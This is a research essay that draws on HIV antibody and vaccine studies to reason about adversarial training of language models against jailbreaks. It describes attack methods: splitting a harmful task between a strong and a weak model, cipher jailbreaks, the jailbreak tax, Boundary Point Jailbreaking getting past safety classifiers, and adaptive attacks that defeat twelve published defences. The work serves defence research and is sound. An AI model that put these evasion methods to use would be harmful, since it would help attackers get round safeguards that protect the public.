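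The same cocktail is harmless if given later. The cell with the better core then survives exposure to any variant, and weakening its contact at either variable site helps against one variant without making it worse against another. Exposure to one variant for too long can do damage, though. Once $h_1$ has reached zero, a stronger contact at the second site still improves the score against B, but it lowers the score against C from 4 to 3, and the cell dies when C is introduced.

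These results depend on the conserved and variable sites being intermixed in one patch. Wang notes that other models had put them in separate patches and had the opposite result, with more variants, and more distant ones, at the start making a broad lineage more likely to take hold. This makes sense because an antibody that binds a wholly conserved patch can bind every variant, so a cocktail of variants eliminates only its competitors.

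### Simulated vaccination schedules

Wang simulated about a thousand surviving germinal centres for each schedule. Each germinal centre began with three founder clones, which multiplied to about 1,500 cells before they started to mutate. The vaccine had a reference variant and two others with the same conserved core but very different surroundings. These two also carried three distracting epitopes. Wang measured breadth as the share of a standard panel of HIV strains that an antibody bound.

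Giving all three variants together produced the narrowest antibodies. Cells that bound a distracting epitope beat cells that bound the target wherever the two competed. Giving the variants one at a time produced the broadest antibodies and the least distraction. Giving the reference first and then a mixture of the other two fell in between.

With no distracting epitopes, the reference followed by a mixture gave about as much breadth as the full sequence if every B cell carried over from one immunization to the next and each cell met one variant at a time. But these antibodies mostly relied on mutations that happened to be common in the test panel, and Wang warns that the model may overstate their breadth because it allows only two forms of each site.

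When only a few cells carried over, the mixture did worse and the sequence did better. Wang attributes this to how hard each schedule was for the cells. With full carry-over, the sequence was too easy, so the population grew quickly and the reaction ended before the cells had collected many mutations. Starting again from a few cells kept the reaction going longer. The mixture was already hard, and losing cells left a population too small to adapt. A sequence also did better than a mixture in an earlier model that Wang and collaborators published in *Cell* in 2015, and Wang reports that experiments in mice supported this result.

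Sachdeva, Husain and colleagues (2019), in *Tuning environmental timescales to evolve and maintain generalists*, asked how quickly the variants should change. They simulated about 500 antibodies that faced two variants in turn, with 12 conserved sites and 7 variable ones. If the variants switched too fast, the specialists died before any of them could mutate into generalists. If they switched too slowly, generalists appeared but drifted back, because there are many more ways to be a specialist than a generalist. The time $\tau$ spent on each variant had to satisfy roughly

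$$\frac{C}{\mu}\;<\;\tau\;<\;\frac{D\log N}{\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the mutation rate and $N$ the size of the population. $C$ reflects how many mutations separate the starting antibodies from a generalist, and $D$ how many generalists are possible. In a small population the lower limit can exceed the upper one, and then no fixed rhythm works reliably.

Their remedy was to switch slowly at first and then speed up, making each period five sixths as long as the one before. After ten switches, a period lasts about 16% of its original length, which is getting close to a mixture. This worked better than any fixed switching rate. The reason, which matters for the comparison with language models, is that fast switching usually killed the population but left the most generalists when the population survived.

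How the variants differ also matters. In a second model, Sachdeva and colleagues used antibodies from a person with HIV, some specialized for one of two viral variants and some able to bind both. Alternating the variants produced generalists, but presenting them together did not. The correlation between the specialists for the two variants was 0.43. When the researchers swapped labels to raise it to 0.78, alternating worked less well, because a specialist for one variant was already nearly a specialist for the other and had to change little.

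### The steps one antibody took

Simulations build in assumptions about which mutations help. *Hierarchical sequence-affinity landscapes shape the evolution of breadth* (Phillips, Maurer and colleagues, 2023) measured the effects of mutations in a real antibody, CH65, which neutralizes many strains of H1 influenza. CH65 differs from its unmutated ancestor by 18 mutations. The researchers set aside two that had no significant effect on binding and made antibodies with every combination of the other 16 ($2^{16}=65{,}536$ in total). They measured how strongly each antibody bound a strain from 1990, a laboratory mutant of that strain that the ancestor could not bind, and a strain from 2006.

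All the antibodies bound the 1990 strain, about 83% bound its mutant, and about 51% bound the 2006 strain. Every antibody that bound the 2006 strain also bound the mutant. The effects of many mutations depended on which others were present. For example, Y35N improved binding to the 2006 strain only after certain earlier mutations were in place, and it reduced binding once many others had accumulated. No single mutation gave the unmutated ancestor measurable binding to the 2006 strain, so selection with that strain alone would not have favored any first mutation.

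Phillips and colleagues then calculated how likely the ancestor was to evolve into CH65 under different exposures, assuming that a mutation is more likely to spread if it improves binding to the current strain. Exposure to the 1990 strain followed by the 2006 strain made this far more likely than either strain alone, the reverse order or a mixture, which they modelled by picking a strain at random for each step.

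This result favours a sequence, but the test is partly circular. The library contained only mutations from one antibody, which evolved in a person who probably met the strains in that order. An antibody that evolved through exposure to a mixture might have shown the opposite. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and their earlier work includes a counterexample, an influenza antibody called CR6261. Much the same mutations improved its binding to several strains, so it could improve against all of them at once when exposed to a cocktail.

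### A lineage that lost its breadth

Exposure to many variants can also reduce antibodies' breadth. A South African donor known as CAP256 produced a family of 33 related HIV antibodies, which neutralized between 2% and 63% of a panel of 46 viruses. *Somatic hypermutation to counter a globally rare viral immunotype drove off-track antibodies* (Sacks, Bhiman and colleagues, 2019) compared close relatives within this family. One antibody neutralized 2% of the panel and another 59%, although both were equally mutated and their heavy chains, the part responsible for the difference in breadth, were 93% identical. Three of the 17 differences between those chains explained the loss of breadth.

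The narrow antibody depended on an unusual feature of the donor's virus. At one site in the epitope, 65.9% of viruses of the same subtype have the amino acid lysine and 6.5% have glutamine. In this donor, the glutamine version dominated at 21 of 28 time points. When Sacks and colleagues changed glutamine to lysine in two of the donor's viruses, the narrow antibody stopped working against them and its broad relative worked better.

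The mutations that limited breadth were also more likely to arise by chance. Before any selection, the three limiting mutations had estimated probabilities of 10%, 14% and 3%, while a mutation in the broad relative had a probability of 0.89%. In another pair of antibodies, the mutation that gave breadth had a probability of 0.019%, compared with 4.7% for the alternative that limited it. The rare variant can't fully explain the narrowness, because most of the antibody family met the same viruses and tolerated both versions of the site. But the case shows how heavy exposure to an unusual variant can favor antibodies that fail against almost all others.

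### Priming, guiding and broadening in macaques

Three vaccine studies in *Nature* in 2026 used a staged approach. Bull and Burnett describe their shared plan, in which a first vaccine recruits the rare B cells that could become broad, the next ones guide those cells towards natural Env, and the last ones present varied natural strains to broaden them.

| Lead author | First vaccine | How the later vaccines guided the cells | Breadth |
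|---|---|---|---|
| Steichen | Env with 20 engineered mutations to help rare B cells bind | Versions with fewer and fewer engineered mutations, then natural Env | 50% in more than a quarter of the animals |
| Marchitto | Engineered Env from the CAP256 donor's virus | Variants based on how the virus escaped antibodies in infected macaques | 20–70%, depending on the animal |
| Guenaga | Natural Env that already bound the ancestor of a broad antibody | Natural Env from another strain | 20–70%, depending on the animal |

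Bull and Burnett give a single range for the last two studies combined, with a mean above 50%. All three regimens needed more than five boosts. Marchitto's team got broadly neutralizing antibodies in 36 weeks, while the other two teams took about two years. Fewer animals responded in Steichen's study, where only 44% neutralized even the strain they had been vaccinated against. The studies targeted different parts of the virus and used small groups, so these numbers don't show which schedule is best.

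Bull and Burnett also say that all three studies finished with a cocktail, but Guenaga's own paper describes giving 12 macaques Env from six strains, one strain at a time (*Vaccination generates broadly cross-neutralizing antibodies to the HIV Env apex*, Guenaga, Ádori and colleagues, 2026). Half of the animals got it as free protein and half on the surface of liposomes, tiny fatty spheres that display many copies. Both groups received the strains in the same order, so the comparison tests the packaging and not the schedule.

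All six animals in the liposome group ended up neutralizing more than 49% of a 67-virus panel that included a few vaccine strains, and the best reached 70%. Most of them already did better than the other group after the fourth strain. After the fifth and sixth strains, five of the six neutralized one to six more viruses on a smaller panel. Late variety seemed to help, but no group stopped at four strains, so its effect is hard to separate from that of giving more vaccine.

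The antibodies tolerated many differences between viruses, but mostly failed when a particular sugar was present near their target. The broadest single antibody neutralized 27 of 52 viruses that lack the sugar. Viruses with the sugar mostly resisted the vaccine's antibodies, though one antibody neutralized three of them. About half of the HIV strains in a large reference collection lack the sugar. Guenaga and colleagues think the antibodies may have had this limit because the six vaccine strains, though varied in other ways, all lacked the sugar too, and they suggest including it next time.

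### A virus that supplied its own sequence

Skelly, Gristick and colleagues (2026), in *Induction of Broadly Neutralizing HIV Antibodies by a Two-Step Mechanism*, used an infection instead of a series of vaccines. They infected macaques with a hybrid of the human and monkey viruses, in which four changes to Env weakened the sugar shield over one loop. Within a year, 14 of 22 animals had broad responses, neutralizing at least three of eight unfamiliar viruses. Another 14 animals were infected with the unchanged virus, and none of them developed broad responses. Some of the 22 had received preparatory vaccines, which made no difference.

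The early antibodies in these animals were narrow and attacked the exposed loop. The virus escaped by changing the loop, and some of the escape mutants had a shorter one that no longer covered the conserved site beneath. B cells could then bind that site, and their antibodies became broader as the virus kept mutating. The first, narrow response was therefore useful mainly because it selected for viruses with that site uncovered. Skelly and colleagues propose a vaccine that skips this step by starting with the short-loop versions of Env, then adding variants with the later mutations, and finishing with a cocktail of natural strains. They are now testing this in macaques.

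They also traced when each animal became able to neutralize each unfamiliar virus, and compared this with the sites where that virus differed from the one the animal was infected with. In 164 of 169 cases, the animal's own virus had mutated at the relevant site before the new ability appeared, or at about the same time. This suggests that the antibodies became broad by encountering the differences one at a time, and seldom worked against a difference they had not encountered. They could still neutralize new viruses, because those viruses combined familiar differences.

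The timing doesn't prove that the mutations produced the breadth, since both increase during an infection and some of the mutations were the virus's response to the broad antibodies. Still, if models learn in a similar way, their resistance to a family of attacks left out of training will depend on whether training covered the components of those attacks. That would fit the CHASE results, in which robustness carried over to attacks with familiar framings but not to translation.

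### Is the order the main obstacle?

Some recent work places the difficulty at the start of the immune response. *Env-antibody coevolution identifies B cell priming as the principal bottleneck*, a study of 122 infected macaques, concludes that antibodies against the tip of Env usually fail to become broad because the right B cells never start responding, not because the later steps are complicated. *Early clonal dominance at priming sets the trajectory* reports that macaques later neutralized HIV better if the first vaccine had recruited several suitable B-cell lineages and one or two of them had then become dominant. In *Rapidly acquired HIV-1 neutralization breadth in a macaquized V2 apex mouse model* (Ghosh, Habib and colleagues, 2026), a single immunization produced some breadth in mice engineered to have suitable B cells from the beginning.

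These results are compatible with the case for a sequence, but a long series of variants may be necessary mainly when the starting cells are poor. If the starting cells are good, fewer steps may be enough.

### The first results in people

In October 2026 Caniels, Prabhakaran and colleagues reported a human trial in *Sequential vaccination matures VRC01-class HIV-1 neutralizing antibodies in humans*. Twelve volunteers had received three doses of an engineered Env designed to activate the precursor B cells of one class of broad antibody. After a median of 80 weeks they received a booster of the natural Env that the first vaccine was based on, and ten received a second. The B cells activated by the first vaccine had survived in all the volunteers, and the booster reactivated some of these cells.

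The researchers made 235 new antibodies from these cells, mostly choosing ones that looked promising. Of the antibodies they tested, 3% neutralized the booster strain before the booster, 15% after the first dose and 17% after the second. They then tested a few of the best against 119 varied viruses, and the leading antibodies from three lineages neutralized 18%, 23% and 31% of them. These are hand-picked single antibodies, so the figures don't measure how well a volunteer's blood would block the virus.

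The trial had no group that received a mixture or any other schedule, so it can't show that the sequence was better than an alternative. The booster may have mattered, though. The lineage of the broadest antibody had lost part of its light chain, which made room for a sugar that blocks the target, and four separate versions of this loss appeared, all after the booster. Caniels and colleagues think the step from the first vaccine to the natural protein was too large for many of the B cells. They want an intermediate vaccine that the cells would still recognize but that differs enough from the first to keep them improving.

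### Predictions for training order

Applied to language models, these findings suggest starting with attacks that the model already resists some of the time. Reinforcement learning in which every answer fails is the closest equivalent to a dying population of B cells. In the first stage of CHASE's defender training, every answer failed for most rewrites. Easier versions of the same attacks might have given the algorithm something to learn from.

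The harmful requests should stay the same from stage to stage while their disguise changes. After training on role-play alone, a model that recognises the harm and one that recognises the role-play can have the same attack success rate against role-play, just as the two B cells in the toy example both score 8 against A. A new family of attacks would distinguish the two models. Each new family should also be quite different from the last. Training on TAP after PAIR would change little because the two are similar, but training on ciphers after persuasion would force the model to rely on different cues.

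Variety should come late, perhaps by switching between attack families slowly at first and then faster, until the training data is a shuffled mixture. The CAP256 lineage also suggests that it is a mistake to give an odd attack too much weight early on. R2D2's training on gibberish suffixes may be an example of this mistake.

The models with separate patches suggest an exception. The constant part of an optimised suffix attack is easy to reach, so mixing these attacks with others of the same kind from the start should do no harm. A staged approach is more useful for ciphers and elaborate stories, where the request is hard to separate from its disguise.

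There are good reasons to doubt the analogy. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the same parameters a little after every batch, so a model that fails on an example isn't eliminated and can still learn from it. In the simulations by Sachdeva and colleagues, rapid switching produced the most generalists whenever the population survived, so their results could equally support mixing the attacks from the start. An antibody also has only one small binding surface, which can't hold a separate solution for every strain, but a model with billions of parameters may be able to learn a separate pattern for every attack family, whatever order the attacks come in.

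Networks tend to lose old skills while they learn new ones, so training in stages would require keeping some of the earlier attacks in the data. The Core War experiments support this, since keeping past winners as opponents reduced cycling.

The closest experiments on language models changed other things along with the order. MixAT did better than alternating between its two kinds of attack, but it also combined them within single examples, and alternating from batch to batch is nearly a mixture already. Each repeat of the CHASE cycle added training as well as new attacks. To isolate the effect of order, researchers would have to train copies of one model on the same attacks and harmless prompts, with equal computation, in staged, reversed and shuffled order. They would then test every copy on an attack family that none had seen.

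## Does escape cost the attacker anything?

A broadly neutralizing antibody usually stays broad because it binds a site the virus needs. A mutation that stops the antibody from binding may also make the virus worse at infecting cells. If a jailbreak similarly has some part that attackers can't change without losing what they want, training a model to recognise that part could give lasting protection. Attackers who can easily change every part may undo broad robustness, however the model acquired it.

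A defense can be useful even when attackers escape it, if escaping makes them weaker. Suppose an antibody blocks 90% of a virus's attempts to infect cells, and a mutation evades the antibody completely but makes the virus 30% less infectious. In a treated person, the mutant succeeds at 70% of the normal rate and the original at 10%, so the mutant takes over. In untreated people, the mutant is less infectious than the original, so it should stay rare.

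### The VRC01 trials

The largest test of this idea in people used VRC01, an antibody that binds the place where HIV's surface protein, Env, attaches to human cells. In *Two Randomized Trials of Neutralizing Antibodies to Prevent HIV-1 Acquisition* (Corey and Gilbert, 2021), 4,623 people at risk of HIV received up to ten infusions of VRC01 or a placebo, eight weeks apart. The researchers measured how well VRC01 neutralized each virus that infected a participant, and called a virus sensitive if less than 1 microgram of VRC01 per millilitre cut infection of cells by 80% in the laboratory. *Neutralization titer biomarker for antibody-mediated prevention of HIV-1 acquisition* (Gilbert, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives each trial's results for sensitive strains. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

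| Reduction in HIV infections | Americas and Europe | Sub-Saharan Africa |
|---|---|---|
| All strains | 26.6% (−11.7 to 51.8) | 8.8% (−45.1 to 42.6) |
| Sensitive strains | 73.0% (27.6 to 89.9) | 78.6% (17.3 to 94.4) |
| Other strains | Near zero | Near zero |

VRC01 worked well against sensitive strains, but too few strains were sensitive for it to have a clear effect overall. This was surprising because the antibody had neutralized a broad range of strains in the laboratory. *Broadly neutralizing monoclonal antibodies for HIV prevention* (Miner, Corey and Montefiori, 2021) reports that VRC01 neutralized about 90% of reference strains by a lenient standard, which allowed up to 50 micrograms and required only a 50% cut in infection. By the standard that predicted protection in the trials, it neutralized 42% of reference strains and 30% of the strains circulating at the trial sites. Most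 of the apparent breadth therefore came from the choice of threshold, and some came from an unrepresentative panel. Both problems also affect tests of language models, where a low attack success rate can depend on a lenient judge or an old set of attacks.

People also needed a much higher dose than laboratory tests might suggest. Gilbert and colleagues divided the concentration of VRC01 in the blood by the concentration that cuts infection by 80% in the laboratory. They estimate that this ratio must be about 32 for 50% protection and about 200 for 90%. The median ratio was 41 against sensitive strains and 1.3 against the most resistant group.

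Most of the resistant viruses were already circulating before the trials. Even a site that the virus needs can change over time. *Features of Recently Transmitted HIV-1 Clade C Viruses that Impact Antibody Recognition* (2016) reports that one major subtype grew harder to neutralize as the epidemic matured. The typical concentration of VRC01 needed to neutralize it rose from 0.48 to 0.69 and then 0.84 micrograms per millilitre, counting only viruses that VRC01 could still neutralize fairly easily.

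### Escape within a few weeks

In *Prophylactic treatment with broadly neutralizing antibody VRC01 selects for escape mutants*, Williamson, Curry and colleagues (2026) looked for new escape in 47 trial participants, each infected by a single strain that VRC01 could neutralize. They compared virus sequences from two blood samples, usually taken about two weeks apart, and tested suspected escape mutations by putting them into the original virus. They counted a mutation as escape if it more than tripled the concentration of VRC01 needed to neutralize the virus. They found escape in 8 of the 26 people who had received VRC01 and in none of the 21 on placebo.

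In all eight people, the virus escaped through mutations at one or more of the same three positions in a short loop of Env. All but one of these mutations occur in fewer than 1% of HIV sequences worldwide, which Williamson and colleagues take as a sign that the mutations make the virus less fit. This evidence is indirect, since a harmless mutation could also be rare if few people make antibodies that favour it. The exception replaced an uncommon form of one site with a more common form, so that virus probably lost little fitness.

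Combining mutations sometimes had a much larger effect than either mutation alone. In one participant's virus, neutralizing two single mutants took 0.33 and 0.59 micrograms per millilitre of the antibody VRC01, while neutralizing double mutants at the same sites took more than 25. A mutation's effect also depended on the rest of the virus. The same mutation made one person's virus resistant to six of eight antibodies and another person's resistant to only one of eight.

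N6 and 1-18, two antibodies that bind the same region as VRC01 but are more potent, mostly kept working against the escape mutants. In this case, potency and resistance to escape went together. But the viruses had mutated under pressure from VRC01, not N6 or 1-18, so the test resembles replaying old jailbreaks against a new model. It doesn't show how well either antibody would work against a virus that had adapted to it.

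Some of the mutations that let the virus escape one antibody also made it between 4 and 44 times as sensitive to another, called CH235.12. Miner and colleagues expect future prevention to rely on combinations of antibodies, partly because a virus would then have to escape at several sites at once.

### Escape can broaden the defence

The virus's escape can also help the immune system. *Viral Escape from Neutralizing Antibodies in Early Subtype A HIV-1 Infection* (Murphy, Yue and colleagues, 2013) describes a Rwandan patient whose first antibodies all attacked one small region of Env. Within two months the virus had escaped through single changes at any of three positions. From a later blood sample the researchers recovered two closely related antibodies that both neutralized the original virus. The first also neutralized one type of early escape variant, and the second neutralized three.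 They had the same heavy chain and differed at only five positions in the light chain, so a few mutations were enough to let an antibody neutralize more of the escape variants.

Neither antibody worked against later escape variants or viruses from other people. The patient eventually developed moderately broad immunity through antibodies that targeted other parts of Env. Murphy and colleagues suggest that the early escapes redirected the immune response towards these parts. One patient isn't enough to establish this, but the explanation is consistent with the macaque infections in which escape mutants exposed a conserved site. Developers get a similar benefit from successful jailbreaks if they discover them and train on them.

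### Is there a conserved site in a jailbreak?

The harmful aim is still the obvious thing for a defense to target, because attackers can disguise it but can't give it up. It is difficult to target because it need not appear in any one prompt.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models (2024)* describes one way to avoid sending a harmful request to a strong model that would refuse it. The attacker splits the task in two, using the strong model for the part that is hard but harmless and a weak model that rarely refuses for the part that is easy but malicious.

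Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much this helps an attacker. They needed questions that strong models refuse and weak models can't answer, because otherwise an attacker would have no reason to split them. They kept 50 multiple-choice biology questions from 4,800 generated candidates. They tried four jailbreak methods and two ways of splitting each question into harmless-looking parts, whose answers a weak open model then combined. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly with the best jailbreak and the best splitting method for each model.

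| Model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% |

Splitting made the most difference on GPT-5, which resisted ordinary jailbreaks best. Its advantage over the best jailbreak was about 32 percentage points there and 12 on o3, but small or absent on the other models. The large gain on GPT-5 is what we would expect if that model had learned to recognise harmful aims under many disguises, because splitting removes the aim from the prompt instead of disguising it. (Some correct answers may be guesses, since the questions are multiple choice. The Claude models' low scores when asked directly are partly by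 design, because the researchers kept only questions that Claude refused.)

GPT-5 answered only about 48% of the smaller questions. But when Brown and colleagues plotted the hidden states of a small Llama model, the smaller questions mostly lay near harmless biology questions, while jailbreaks lay near the refused ones. A defence that strengthens the model's internal signal of harm would therefore have little signal to strengthen in the smaller questions.

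The harmful aim is still there, like a conserved site in immunology, but it is visible only when a user's requests are viewed together. Brown and colleagues therefore propose stateful defences, which keep a record of each user's requests and look for misuse across them. Adversarial training on single prompts can't teach a model to find the aim, and an attacker could hide it from a stateful defence too by spreading the parts over several accounts or companies.

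Dual-use questions are harder still, because the same answer can serve honest and dishonest purposes. Brown and colleagues describe people who used language models to get remote jobs under false identities. These people asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as an honest applicant might. Brown and colleagues also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a leading set of questions about weapons-related knowledge. The researchers consider most of these questions close to misuse but not harmful in themselves, so answering them is not necessarily a failure. But if some of this knowledge would help an attacker, a model can't tell from the question whether an attacker or a student is asking, and refusing both would be over-refusal.

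The harmful aim is therefore a good feature for a defense to detect when a request is harmful in itself and can't easily be split into smaller requests, because the attacker can't change the aim without giving up the attack. For other requests, the defender needs information about the user or the wider task that the prompt doesn't contain.

### The jailbreak tax

The closest thing to a fitness cost in a jailbreak is a worse answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, define the tax as

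$$\text{tax}=\frac{A_{\text{base}}-A_{\text{jail}}}{A_{\text{base}}}$$

where $A_{\text{base}}$ is the accuracy of the model before anyone trained or instructed it to refuse, and $A_{\text{jail}}$ is its accuracy when jailbroken, counting only the questions it answers.

Judging whether instructions for a weapon are correct takes expertise that few people have, so the researchers used questions with known answers. They trained models to refuse harmless mathematics or multiple-choice biology questions, then jailbroke them and graded the answers. To test a model's own safety training, they reworded school mathematics problems to be about crimes or weapons. To control for the odd wording, they also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions.

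The tax varied widely between attacks. On school mathematics, PAIR's tax on Llama 3.1 70B reached 91%, which means the model solved about 8% of the problems instead of the 93.9% it solved when unrestricted. Giving the model a long series of example conversations in which the assistant complies had almost no tax. Attacks with similar success rates could have very different taxes. On the reworded mathematics problems, PAIR and a related attack, TAP, got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, with a tax of at most 26%.

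If PAIR often elicits wrong answers, a judge that scores only how specific and convincing a response is may count successes that would be useless to an attacker. A defence that stops PAIR may therefore prevent less harm than its success rate suggests.

### A shrinking cost

Nikolić and colleagues found that the tax did not fall as Llama 3.1 grew from 8 to 405 billion parameters. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found the opposite for newer models. They applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless science questions from five benchmarks, mostly in biology, and tried ten ways of prompting for a good answer. Averaged over jailbreaks and benchmarks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length.

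The choice of attacks may explain the disagreement. Of Zhu and colleagues' 28 jailbreaks, 19 use ciphers, which a model has to decode before it can answer. Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku 4.5 could not. None of the 28 needs a language model to write it, so the comparison leaves out PAIR and TAP, the attacks with the highest tax in the earlier study. Nobody has shown that the tax on those two has also shrunk.

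The loss was larger on questions that need more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and 12.0% on the biology questions in WMDP, which mostly test recall. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. Small losses can also add up over a long task. If a disguise adds an 8% chance of error to each of ten steps, an attacker gets all ten right only 43% as often.

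Even a large tax may not protect anyone if the model would otherwise refuse. Suppose a model answers 1% of direct requests and a jailbreak raises this to 60% with a tax of one third. The attacker then gets about 40% of what an unrestricted model would provide, compared with 1% from asking directly. The comparison with models the attacker can use freely matters more. Brown and colleagues therefore define misuse uplift as the share of harmful tasks an attacker completes with the strong model minus the share a weak, unrestricted model completes alone. By that measure, the tax on the best models is small. With long reasoning, jailbroken Opus 4.6 beat Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five benchmarks and came within a few percentage points of Opus 4.5 on four, which amounts to a setback of roughly one model generation for the attacker.

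Better defences might still make jailbroken answers less accurate by forcing attackers into more elaborate disguises. Zhu and colleagues found some support for this, because jailbreaks that added more text to the prompt reduced the quality of the answers more. They also tested the jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers, separate models that block harmful exchanges, and most failed to get past them. One elaborate cipher got past them on 52% to 92% of 25 harmful prompts, depending on the model, but it also reduced the model's accuracy by about a third.

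An attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking avoided this trade-off. It uses a search program to find strings of text that mislead the classifier when placed before the question. It got past the classifiers on 92–100% of the prompts and reduced the accuracy of the answers by less than 5%. Strings that fooled the classifier more thoroughly did no more damage to the answers. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the model ignores the string and answers the question after it. If so, the classifier must have been relying on features that an attacker can change with little effect on the answers.

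All of these questions were harmless, so the study measures how much a disguise distracts the model. It assumes that the loss would be the same on harmful requests, and it covers models from one company.

### Where the comparison fails

A mutation can end a virus's lineage if it impairs the virus's ability to enter cells, copy itself or spread. A jailbreak prompt has no fitness of its own, because it needs to work only when someone uses it. If a new version fails, the attacker loses a little time and can go back to the old one. The jailbreak tax reduces what the attacker gains, but it makes the prompt less likely to be used again only if the attacker notices that the answer is wrong.

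Viruses mutate at random, whereas attackers can read a refusal, guess its cause and plan around it. This difference is smaller for attacks such as AutoDAN, which also relies on mutation and selection. But some attackers divide a request between two models, which takes planning that viruses can't do.

Successful attacks also spread differently from resistant viruses. Williamson and colleagues note that resistant viruses may disappear before they can spread, because VRC01 stays in the body for only a limited time. But an attacker can publish a working prompt, and thousands of people can copy it word for word that day. Zhu and colleagues obtained 135 usable strings from a single run of the search program. Everyone who uses a hosted model also faces the same model, whereas a mutation can have quite different effects in two people's viruses.

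The same uniformity also helps the defender, because a company that retrains a hosted model protects all its users at once, and the protection doesn't fade. The HIV antibody VRC01 has to be given to each person separately, and in the trials it stopped working even against sensitive viruses once its level in the blood fell too low. But retraining a hosted model doesn't change copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

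### The part with a mathematical basis

One link between adversarial examples and immunity is more than a metaphor. Rademaker, Bengio and François (2019), in *Attack and defence in cellular decision-making*, studied T cells, immune cells that respond to fragments of foreign protein and ignore fragments of the body's own. In their model, a T cell tells them apart by how long they stay bound. If there are $L_i$ fragments of type $i$, each binding for a time $\tau_i$, and all attach equally readily, the cell computes

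$$T=\frac{\sum_i L_i\,\tau_i^{N}}{\sum_i L_i\,\tau_i^{m}}$$

and responds if $T$ exceeds a threshold. The top of the fraction represents signals that activate the cell, and the bottom represents signals that restrain it. $N$ and $m$ are whole numbers, with $N$ larger than $m$. With only one type of fragment, $T=\tau^{N-m}$, which depends on the binding time but not on the number of fragments.

The cell can fail to detect foreign fragments when they are mixed with the body's own. Suppose $N=4$ and $m=2$, the values that best matched the experiments, and the cell should respond to anything that binds for more than 8 seconds, so the threshold is $8^2=64$. A hundred foreign fragments that bind for 10 seconds give a score of 100. Adding a thousand of the body's own fragments, which bind for 3 seconds, lowers the score to 57, and the cell no longer responds, even though all the foreign fragments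 are still there. Immunologists call this effect of the weaker-binding fragments antagonism.

The standard attack on image classifiers computes the slope of the classifier's score $J$ with respect to every pixel of an image $x$ and shifts each pixel slightly in the most damaging direction:

$$\eta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

Here $\eta$ is the change to the image and $\epsilon$ is its size. Rademaker and colleagues applied the same formula to the T cell's score, treating the binding properties at each receptor as pixels. In simple versions of the model, the resulting attack is antagonism by many weakly bound fragments.

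The formula for $T$ shows why the simple versions are vulnerable. Adding a thousand fragments that each bind for only 0.3 seconds to a mix containing the hundred foreign ones lowers the score by 23% if $m=1$, but by less than 1% if $m=2$, because squaring a small binding time makes it negligible. When $m=2$, the most damaging fragments are those that bind for almost long enough to trigger a response. Rademaker and colleagues used this idea to defend networks that recognise handwritten digits, by filtering out small changes before they can add up.

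The continuous attacks used to train language models take repeated steps of the same kind, so part of the mathematics carries over. A suffix attack looks somewhat like antagonism, since the harmful request stays in the prompt while added text weakens the model's response to it. But no one has shown that a language model's decision to refuse has the form of $T$. The proof also concerns T cells, which don't undergo affinity maturation, and it includes nothing like an escape mutation, a cipher or a divided request. A 2025 review by Bourassa, Achar and colleagues, *Learning the principles of T cell antigen discernment*, still listed a theory of adversarial immune strategies among the field's future problems.

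## Do the gains survive an attacker who adapts?

Researchers usually test a defence on attacks that existed before they finished it, but a real attacker can adapt to the finished defence. Few of the results so far come from tests against adaptive attacks, the most demanding kind of unseen attack.

### Why a fixed test set overstates robustness

Let $S(a,\theta)$ be the share of harmful requests on which attack $a$ succeeds against a model with parameters $\theta$. A fixed test covers a set $A_0$ of known attacks, while an attacker can choose from a larger set $A$ that includes them. Therefore

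$$\max_{a\in A_0} S(a,\theta)\;\le\;\max_{a\in A} S(a,\theta)$$

and a fixed test can underestimate the best available attack but never overestimate it, as long as the judge is accurate.

The gap tends to widen during development because developers know the test attacks $A_0$ when they choose $\theta$. Even if they don't train on these attacks, they can compare several versions of the model and release the one that scores best.

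Suppose that 1,000 attacks are possible and 100 of them work on a model. The developer knows 50 attacks, finds that 5 of them work, and repairs the model until none do. If the repairs have no effect on other attacks, 95 of the 950 unknown ones still work, and an attacker who tries them at random needs about 10 tries to find one. If the repairs also stop 76 of those 95, the attacker needs about 50 tries. A fixed test of the 50 known attacks gives a success rate of zero in both cases, so it can't show whether the repairs also protect against unknown attacks.

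### Twelve defences, attacked again

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original studies had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to work and tuned it to that defence. They also checked the successes by hand to exclude any that the automatic scoring had counted wrongly.

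| Type of defence | Name | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | More than 95% each |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training | Circuit breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | More than 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
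| | MELON | 95% |

(The rates are shares of harmful requests or of test scenarios, depending on the benchmark, so they don't rank the defences.)

The training defences did as badly as the rest. A fixed set of injections reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to ignore planted instructions, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Circuit breakers had held up well against GCG and PAIR in tests by Hu and colleagues, but the attack that Nasr and colleagues tuned against them succeeded on every HarmBench request.

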